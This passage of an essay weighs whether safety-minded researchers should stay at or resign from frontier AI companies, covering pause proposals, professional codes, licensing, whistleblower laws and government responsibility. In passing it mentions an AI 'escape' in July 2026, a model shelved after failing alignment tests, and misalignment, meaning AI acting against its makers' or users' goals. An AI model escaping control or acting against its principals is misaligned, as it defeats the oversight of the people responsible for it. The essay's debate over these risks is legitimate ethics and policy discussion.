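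He does not condemn the people who stay. He writes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to release. He also rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, or one American company before another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

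Bengio's confession shows that a brilliant and decent person can deceive himself about his work for years, but not that everyone who stays is doing so now. Someone who has given up a fortune to leave also has a motive to believe that leaving was right. Bengio has an interest too, since he was recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. But Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so he could suggest a place to go, which makes his request more reasonable.

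### Alexander's case against stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander thought that people worried about AI had become too fond of such appeals. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) coins the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to describe the view that the only ethical course is to stop at once and warn the public, with no plan for what happens if everyone else carries on. According to this view, companies and countries should stop whether or not their rivals do, and employees should quit even if they do safety research or think their company is morally better than its competitors.

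Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause that lasts for decades if possible, while researchers learn how to make superintelligence safe. If governments don't agree to it, he would fall back on Plan C, in which the companies that take the danger seriously pause together for as long as their lead over less careful companies lasts. If they are six months ahead, they spend that time on safety research, with help from AI systems that are almost superintelligent. Just before the others catch up, they release the safest superintelligence they can make. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that has failed to pause.

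Plan C works better if careful companies have a long lead and good safety teams. If the most worried employees resign, these companies may lose both. Alexander objects to giving up these advantages for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

His argument is easier to test with numbers. Let p be the chance of a global pause, a the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and c the chance that it survives under Plan C:

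chance of survival = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Suppose the chance of a pause (p) is 10%, the chance of survival with a pause (a) is 90%, and the chance of survival under Plan C without one (c) is 50%. The total chance of survival is then 9% + 45% = 54%, and most of it comes from Plan C, although a pause would be much safer. Now suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 12% but makes Plan C a tenth less likely to work, lowering c to 45%. The table compares this case with one in which Plan C was unlikely to work from the start.

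| Chance that Plan C works | Survival if few resign | Survival if many resign |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, or 45% after the resignations | 54% | 50% |
| 10%, or 9% after the resignations | 18% | 19% |

With these invented numbers, resignations do harm if Plan C is fairly promising and a little good if it is nearly hopeless. If resignations don't damage Plan C at all, as some of Alexander's critics believe, they do good in both cases. The two sides therefore need to argue about how likely Plan C is to succeed and how much resignations would reduce its chances.

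Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, partly because there are too few robots for an AI to survive without people, so careful companies would waste their lead by pausing now. He also thinks companies will stop listening to critics who treat working for them as indecent, since such critics seem to want AI to fail. And he says nobody will ever know for certain that an AI is safe, so a pause until it is safe would never end. The post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, though Decker promises his views are independent of his sponsor.

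If Decker is right about the three years, companies should save their lead for later. But a treaty can take years to negotiate, so somebody has to start before the danger arrives. His own analogy undermines his argument about certainty. He compares trusting an AI to learning a foreign language, where nobody can prove that two people understand each other and they have to settle for understanding "enough". A pause could likewise end once an AI was safe enough.

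### Who has to justify what?

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He thinks anybody who carries on needs an extremely good reason. He accepts that a large part of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop would help even Plan C on balance, though he isn't sure, and he agrees that extreme calls could do damage.

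The burden of justification does not refute Alexander, because he has offered a reason to carry on. That burden matters most to someone who has heard both sides and still can't tell whether her work helps or harms. Mowshowitz would tell her to stop, whereas Alexander thinks stopping could be a fatal mistake too. Mowshowitz seems right about capability researchers, who are adding to the danger and only hoping that something good will come of it. His rule gives safety researchers much less guidance, since they are not clearly helping to build the dangerous technology.

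Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a different complaint. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) borrows a distinction from Alexander's own early essays between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A side that relies on the second kind can win only "by coincidence". Buterin thinks racing to build AI is a weapon of the second kind. Under Plan C, the good side would build powerful AI quickly before the bad side does, and he sees little practical difference between this and a crude nationalist call for America to dominate the world with AI. He claims only medium confidence in any of this.

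Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and a Chinese company each believe they are the careful one. Under Plan C all three should race, and each will take the others' speed as proof that it must go faster. Alexander can answer that the plan ends with a long, expensive pause, which a company that only wants to win would never accept. But until the pause begins, a careful company and a reckless one behave in much the same way. Outsiders could tell them apart only if the careful one had made a commitment to pause that it could not easily undo.

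### Ukraine, Mexico and a doomsday device

Alexander replied to Buterin with four comparisons, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes in full before offering others. Alexander thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He would welcome a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons but does not want a country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it because bad people would dominate the site if good people left.

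Ben Pace objects that joining the AI race is more like joining a militia in Mexico. In his analogy, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that defeated the cartels would not reward the militia. Pace also imagines a company that works on AI safety until it decides to build a doomsday device itself, because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one. He asks whether a good employee should stay.

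The comparisons differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not endanger the world, but an AI company that wins the race has built what people fear. Pace's examples are closer to AI in this respect, but two of them put the reader in charge of a government that can punish both sides. A government strong enough to stop every AI company could impose Alexander's Plan A, but he is asking what people should do when no such government exists or is willing to act. Nuclear disarmament is his best comparison, although a country can deter attacks by keeping old bombs in storage, while a company can stay ahead in AI only by building something more dangerous every few months.

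### What should a company do?

Alexander's definition of SURA covers both companies and employees, but they have different powers. A company can stop training, resume it later and make offers to its rivals, while an employee who quits can rarely reverse that decision.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the proposal. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that works like this:

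1. A frontier AI company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research as well.
2. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and invites other companies and governments to improve it.
3. It moves the affected staff to safety research and products, and does not dismiss them.
4. If the others do not pause too, it resumes training.

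Most of Alexander's argument does not apply to this proposal, because the company keeps its staff and has a plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving argues against the seemingly simpler option of promising to pause when others do, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies are bad at. His own plan has some of the same problem, since the company must later decide whether its rivals have failed to follow. The company could avoid some of this difficulty by announcing a restart date at the beginning.

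How much a company loses by pausing depends on how far ahead it is. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when it needs one. With a lead that short, a month's pause could put Anthropic behind a competitor. But Plan C also looks weak, because the company would have only a few weeks to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. A company that wants to keep its lead for Plan C should be able to say roughly how long the lead is and what it will do with the time.

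In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. In September he decided that Anthropic's "race to the top" was no longer enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. But in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

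Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies something like Irving's reasoning to countries in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as America could manage without losing. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how hard the technical problem is. A company with a modest lead can hope to solve a problem that takes a year or two of careful work, but no company has a long enough lead to solve one that takes ten.

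Nate Soares has argued that people who choose to race take on a greater duty to change the conditions that make racing seem necessary. At the very least, they should be frank about the danger. Soares points to a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei answered that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high" and that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Governments will not negotiate a pause to avoid a danger that industry leaders play down, so people who race only because there is no agreement to stop should be the first to explain why the world needs one.

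He should also be ready to accept an agreement that requires his own company to give something up. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find this hard, because there are reasonable objections to every way of pacing AI, and Anthropic's staff may be unable to separate those objections from their wish to stay ahead.

### What should a capability researcher do?

A capability researcher who accepts Plan C can argue that she is lengthening the lead of a company that will use it well. But her discoveries rarely help only her employer. Suppose her work lets the company reach a dangerous level of AI three weeks sooner, and its rivals respond by getting there two weeks sooner. The company's lead has grown by one week, but everyone else has two fewer weeks to write laws, negotiate or do safety research before careless companies reach that level. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race in several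 ways, such as by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google with its progress, and by releasing models that Chinese developers learn from through distillation (training one model on another's answers).

So even on Alexander's view, she should stay in capability research only if she has good reason to believe her company will stop in time. Its managers' good intentions are not enough, because its plans may change. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to regard progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Someone who joined under the first policy and never reconsidered would now be doing work she might once have refused.

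A capability researcher who fears catastrophe may be able to move to safety work instead of resigning. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic recently moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. If her employer agrees to move her, she can stop adding to the danger and keep her access and income. If it refuses, she learns something useful about its priorities.

### What should a safety researcher do?

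The case for staying is much stronger for safety researchers, because Plan C fails without good safety teams and because some work requires models that nobody outside the company can use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice from Benton. He had spent years studying the dangers of advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announces that he will help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Someone will decide how Claude should behave, and it may as well be a person who has thought hard about how AI could go wrong.

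Bengio complains that such work is not slowing the race enough. A safety researcher can therefore ask whether her results have made the company change or delay anything. If they have only reassured people, she should probably take her skills elsewhere, as Benton did. It also matters whether outsiders could do her work. A specialist who studies the weaknesses of unreleased models may have to work inside the company, but someone who writes standards for testing may have more influence at an independent group, whose verdict nobody can dismiss as the company's own.

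Employees who stay can still speak out. An essay on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2025) urges safety-minded people at AI companies who think the race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban to say so publicly. This would address Bengio's complaint better than silent good work can, because the public would learn that the people responsible for safety do not think the situation is safe. The company might stop listening to such employees, or stop letting them speak for it. But if it punished them for repeating what its chief executive says about the risk of extinction, they would have a good reason to leave.

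### Does leaving work?

Unlike Rotblat's unexplained departure from Los Alamos, Coxon's resignation attracted attention and encouraged others to speak. It prompted Hubinger's post about human extinction, and later that month Cooper questioned Amodei in almost the same words. Benton wrote his explanation the week of the resignation, and Bengio quoted Coxon a month later. Bengio had been struck by an interview, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), in which Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among people who accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

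It is harder to show that resignations changed policy. Amodei called for slower progress in the month Coxon resigned, but he gave the speed of recent advances as his first reason. The UN Security Council invited Bengio to speak about the summer's accidents, which would have alarmed governments even if no one had resigned. The resignations probably made these warnings more believable, since officials could hear the same fears from people who had just given up well-paid jobs, but that is only a guess.

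The effect on hiring is also uncertain. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, and it can presumably replace them, though perhaps not with people as good. Alexander has reason to worry about who the replacements are, because if the most worried people leave each year and the least worried apply for their jobs, the company will gradually lose the staff who would object to a reckless launch. This worry applies mostly to quiet departures, since a public resignation can make the remaining staff more willing to object, as Hubinger's and Marks's posts suggest.

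### Does staying work?

The people who stay can point to real changes. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next big pretraining run and moving researchers to safety, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. No outside critic could have run those tests on an unreleased model and blocked its release. CA23 rejects Anthropic's strategy overall but says the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

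Zarkesh also gives two examples on the other side, in which he thinks safety gave way to competition. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It had also decided to stop offering businesses "zero data retention", under which it keeps no record of what they do with its models, and then reversed the decision. Zarkesh was most disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

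Anthropic made its recent sacrifices in the months when several of its employees had resigned and others were criticising it publicly, so nobody can tell how much of the credit belongs to those who left and how much to those who stayed. The two groups may have helped each other, since a manager is more likely to listen to a worried researcher after watching another resign and explain why on the front pages. The threat to resign is useful only to employees who would really leave. A researcher who stays should therefore decide in advance what would make her leave, and tell somebody who will remind her of it.

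## Do oaths, codes and whistleblower laws work?

A researcher can set a rule for herself by deciding in advance when she would resign. Professional societies try to set such rules for a whole field, and lawmakers have begun to protect AI staff who report dangers. So far, most of these rules are weakly enforced.

### An oath for scientists

In *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century*, Rotblat (1999) proposed that science graduates take an oath like the doctors' Hippocratic Oath when they receive their degrees. He thought humanity's future was now in scientists' hands, as a patient's life is in a doctor's. He expected the oath only to have "an important symbolic value" and perhaps to make young scientists think about wider issues.

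The pledge he backed came from the Pugwash group in the United States. Signers promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", and to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act. The biologist Lewis Wolpert, who quoted the pledge in full in a critical reply, complained that nobody who kept it could work for the army. He asked whether people would have praised Western physicists for refusing to build the atomic bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war.

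The pledge is probably looser than Wolpert feared, since a weapon designer can say that he intends to prevent a war. The word "intended" causes a worse problem, because it lets signers recklessly endanger people they don't mean to harm. Hardly any AI researcher intends to harm anyone, so a researcher who thinks her work has a 10% chance of killing everybody could sign the pledge and keep it, provided she thought about the ethics first.

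Rotblat also wanted ethics committees, under each country's academy of sciences, to examine research proposals for long-term dangers, perhaps starting with genetic engineering. These could achieve more than an oath, because a committee can judge a plan when its author is too attached to it to do so. But he wanted the committees to be made up of eminent scientists, so Senator Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar would apply to them too.

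### Codes for programmers, chemists and biologists

Engineering codes put public safety first. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes the code of the IEEE, a large engineers' association, which requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, rewrote its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992. ACM (2018) also makes the public good paramount and requires members to report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". Members may disclose confidential information to the appropriate authorities if it is evidence of a breach of the law or the code. They must also take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning.

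This is a demanding standard, but ACM can enforce it only against its own members. Someone normally has to complain within 180 days. If the case goes to the society's full council, three-quarters of the council must agree on a penalty. The worst penalty is expulsion, and an expelled AI researcher could keep working in the field.

Chemists and biologists have guidelines written for other codes to draw on. Experts from 24 countries drew up the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* in 2015 to support the treaty it oversees, which bans chemical weapons. Under these guidelines, chemists should report any misuse of chemicals or chemical knowledge to the authorities, and those who supervise others should also ensure that their staff do no harm. *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), from China and Pakistan, sets out ten principles for biologists and counts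 funders and managers as scientists. Under these principles, scientists should consider misuse at every stage of research and weigh benefits against harms when they publish, but they are not explicitly required to report a colleague.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it asks of people who see a danger | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge backed by Rotblat | Graduates who sign it | To think before acting | Nothing |
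| ACM code | ACM members | To report it, and perhaps blow the whistle | Expulsion at worst |
| Hague guidelines | Nobody directly | To report misuse to the authorities | Nothing, unless an employer adopts them |
| Tianjin guidelines | Nobody directly | To manage the risk and help prevent misuse | Nothing, unless an institution adopts them |

Chemists and biologists have a great advantage over AI researchers because treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons. Everyone knows the worst use of their skills, so their guidelines only have to restate the ban. No treaty specifies which systems AI researchers must not build, so anyone writing a code for AI would have to settle that first.

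### Does reading a code change anyone's mind?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants were asked to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it rested on the ACM code, and were shown a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and for each chose one of two actions or "unsure".

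The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% of those who saw the code chose to stay late, as did 84% of those who did not.

With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the answers of one person in ten. Participants also said only what they would do, and they might act differently under pressure from a manager. Both groups were told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the text of a code adds to a general appeal to behave well. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found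 no significant effect.

One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written such software, but some of the others would. A real disaster plausibly stays in people's minds longer than a list of principles does, though students who follow the news may simply be more careful.

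A code may be more useful to someone who already knows what is right, because she can point to it when she refuses an order. This helps only if her employer respects the code. Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities.

### Why do programmers not need a licence?

Medical codes have force because the law requires doctors to hold a licence, and a doctor who loses it cannot go on treating patients. Many engineers who sign off designs for bridges and buildings also need a licence. In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018).

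ACM opposed licensing software engineers. White and Simons (2002), in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*, explained that candidates would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics, which programmers hardly need. They also thought the public would take a licence as a guarantee that its holder could write reliable software, and nobody knew enough to guarantee that. Few programmers wanted a licence. NCEES, which runs the American engineering licensing exams, introduced one for software engineers in 2013. 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019.

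False guarantees are an even more serious worry for frontier AI, because developers cannot fully predict what their models will do. But a licence does not have to guarantee success. Surgeons lose patients, but a medical board can still remove one who operates drunk. Likewise, an AI licensing board could exclude a researcher who hid a failed safety test, without claiming that anyone knows how to build a safe superintelligence.

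Some American lawmakers would rather license AI models. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would be easier to run than a licence for thousands of researchers, but the approving agency would depend on information from the company and its staff.

### The right to warn

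In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

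AI researchers calling for more oversight argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have to tell governments very little. Until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks the researchers feared involved nothing illegal. Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of 'human extinction' threat without further oversight* lists what they wanted from the companies: an end to non-disparagement agreements, an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and no retaliation against people who go public if that process fails.

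Going to the public last is sensible when the details could help an attacker. But telling a regulator first works only if the regulator can do something about the problem.

### California's two tiers

California gave AI staff some of this protection in September 2025 with SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law covers developers that have used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Any of their employees can safely tell the government that the company has broken the law, for example by misleading people about its safety measures or failing to report a serious incident. A smaller group, whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, can also safely report a catastrophic risk when the company hasn't broken any law.

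These "covered employees" can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for it or use a contract to stop them, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it, and the burden of proof shifts to the company. That shift is valuable because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

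The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with their directors at least every quarter.

However, a risk is catastrophic under the law only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This part of the law would not have protected a safety researcher at OpenAI who had foreseen the escape of July 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face, unless she could reasonably expect harm on that scale. LawAI fears that people will keep quiet because nobody can calculate such figures for a new kind of danger. New York's law, by contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person.

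Many people who might spot a danger are not protected. An analysis for the California Assembly records that lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, although companies often hire contractors to look for flaws in their models. Outside evaluators have no protection either, and in late 2026 the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

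SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who speaks to the public, even in an emergency. When Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks criticised AI development in posts in September 2026, they were relying mostly on Anthropic's tolerance. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger deterrent. If the danger an employee reports is legal, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on it.

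### Europe and Congress

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. The directive also protects a whistleblower's relatives, which California's law does not. LawAI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But because the directive focuses on breaches of law, it does little for someone who fears a system that complies with the law.

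In the United States, federal law has long protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. Private-sector employees have only separate laws that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply the standard for government employees to AI companies and extend it to national security dangers. The OpenAI researcher in the example would not have to estimate casualties. The bill would protect reports made inside or outside the company if the employee reasonably believed them, and it would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the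 strongest proposal, though they think it still leaves gaps.

Even campaigners for AI safety have not made whistleblower protection their first priority. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent Senate leaders a list of minimum safeguards, and mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved attention. The same month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, possibly including California's whistleblower protections. The three main frontier AI bills in Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues, but they were still proposals.

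### Must people speak up at their own expense?

Codes make individuals responsible for reporting dangers, but the law still leaves them to bear many of the consequences. This seems unfair, because everyone benefits from a good warning, while the person who gives it may lose her job, her shares and, if she is on a work visa, her right to stay in the country. One could argue that a society has no right to demand such warnings until it is willing to protect the people who give them.

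The pledge that Rotblat backed asks more of its signers, who accept that the demands on them "might be great". There is a good argument for this. If a pool's owner threatens to fire any lifeguard who leaves her chair, and a child starts to drown, the lifeguard should still dive in. The threat is outrageous and gives her a complaint against the owner, but it doesn't entitle her to let the child die. Likewise, if a researcher has good evidence that her company is about to put millions of lives at risk, losing her job is not a sufficient reason to say nothing.

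Unlike a lifeguard diving in to rescue someone, a whistleblower often cannot expect her action to help. Nobody has a duty to ruin herself to make a report that officials will ignore. The duty to report is therefore strongest where someone can act on the warning. A government that gives no agency the power to act weakens both the warning and the duty to give it. The harm a whistleblower risks by speaking also lessens her blame for staying silent, much more if she is a contractor who fears deportation than if she is a rich executive.

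Executives can reduce the unfairness without waiting for Congress. They could promise in every contract, including those with contractors and outside evaluators, not to punish anyone who reports a danger to a regulator in good faith. This would burden companies far less than slowing down, and it would leave their staff with fewer excuses for keeping quiet.

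## How do builders compare with users, governments and the public?

The people who build frontier AI have help in creating the danger. Governments let AI companies operate, customers pay for the products, and voters elect politicians who leave the companies alone. Whether this makes the builders any less responsible depends on how much each group contributes to the danger, what it knows, what it could do to prevent a catastrophe, and what it gains.

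| Group | Contribution | Knowledge | Power to prevent harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Design and train the models | The most detailed, and partly secret | Each can stop its own work but not its rivals' | Revenue, shares, fame |
| Governments | Permit the work, and sometimes encourage it | General warnings, plus what companies report | Can bind every company in their territory | Taxes, economic and military strength |
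| Users | Pay a little each | Usually vague | Hardly any alone | A useful service |
| The public | Almost none | Mostly from the news | Votes and protest | Perhaps new medicines and cheaper goods |

The companies typically contribute and know the most, which matters most for blame, while governments typically have the most power, which matters most for duties to prevent harm. But a minister who reads secret reports may know more than most of an AI company's staff.

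### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues put a similar question to 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems able to cause mass harm. For most questions, each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

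For each risk, the experts rated how responsible various groups were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by three things:

- obligation, or how far the group should take the lead in dealing with the risk
- capability, or whether it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm

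Developers of general-purpose AI, who train models that people can use for many tasks, received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. So did governments, regulators and the bodies that write technical standards. The public mostly received 2 or 3, and users no more than a moderate rating, although the experts thought these two groups were the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that people outside the industry lack the "agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. Another thought governments had even more responsibility than companies, because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

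These ratings measure duties to act more than blame. Obligation and capability concern what a group should and can do next, and the experts were considering harms that might occur over the following five years. Causal influence is closer to blame, but people can cause harm innocently, and the definition leaves out what a group knew and whether it had a good reason for what it did. By this definition, a fire brigade would be highly responsible for dealing with a fire that an arsonist started. Since the experts gave one rating for obligation, capability and causal influence together, a company might get a 5 for making a dangerous model while a government gets a 5 because it can pass laws.

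Saeri and colleagues note that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than others, and they think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them. The survey is therefore better evidence of what specialists want companies and governments to do than of who deserves blame. On average, the experts thought practical precautions by companies and governments would reduce the chance of AI with dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030 to about 12%, from 21.5% if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

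In *Unmitigated?*, the same team (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see whether companies acknowledge the risks they are supposed to address. They found no apparent link between how responsible the experts thought a type of company was for a risk and whether such companies acknowledged it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, eleven mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its makers or users. None of the 100 companies mentioned the danger of developers racing each other.

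The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded when the team chose its companies in December 2025. Anthropic has since warned investors about existential risk, so the companies at the centre of the dispute may be franker than the rest. Mentioning a risk also doesn't show that a company is managing it, and some companies may manage risks they don't mention. But people who relied on large companies' published reports would learn very little about the gravest risks, which makes ignorance easier to excuse in a customer or a voter than in someone who works on the models.

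### Governments can bind every rival

If Anthropic stops training AI models, OpenAI and Google can carry on. A government can make all three stop, send inspectors and punish anyone who cheats. Several governments together can do this across borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that states halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications. No company could impose such a halt, because it has no authority over the others.

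States also forbid anyone else to protect the public by force. A citizen who believes a data centre is about to produce something lethal may not break in and switch it off. A state that takes this option away from people owes them protection in return, and no company has this special obligation.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, often applied to environmental dangers, under which governments should not delay preventing serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They argue that this is a general principle of international law. They add that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, as well as not to kill them. If they are right, a government cannot justify inaction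 by saying that nobody knows how likely extinction is.

They admit that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires. The principle also gives little guidance on how strict the rules should be, because the deaths that a long delay might cause would be irreversible too. But it is a good argument against governments that have hardly tried to address the risk. Druzin and colleagues point out that even the European Union's AI Act, which bans some systems outright, does not directly address the risk of extinction. California's governor vetoed a state bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024.

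American presidents of both parties have asked AI companies to look after safety themselves. *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023) records Joe Biden recalling a meeting with company leaders to stress their responsibility for making safe products. In September 2026, after a summer of accidents, President Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord as a call to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

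Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to Common Dreams. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it does not reject all cooperation. But officials who refuse binding rules after so many warnings will share the blame if that choice turns out to have been reckless. They can reply that strict rules would hold back useful work or let China get ahead. But competition with China is a reason to seek an agreement that binds both countries, and it does not justify leaving companies to police themselves.

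Governments are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If the comparison is fair, it adds to the companies' duties. Until a law exists, nobody outside a company can reliably stop it from starting a dangerous training run, so its executives have the greatest duty to act while they say they are waiting for Congress.

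### Does asking for a law pass on the duty?

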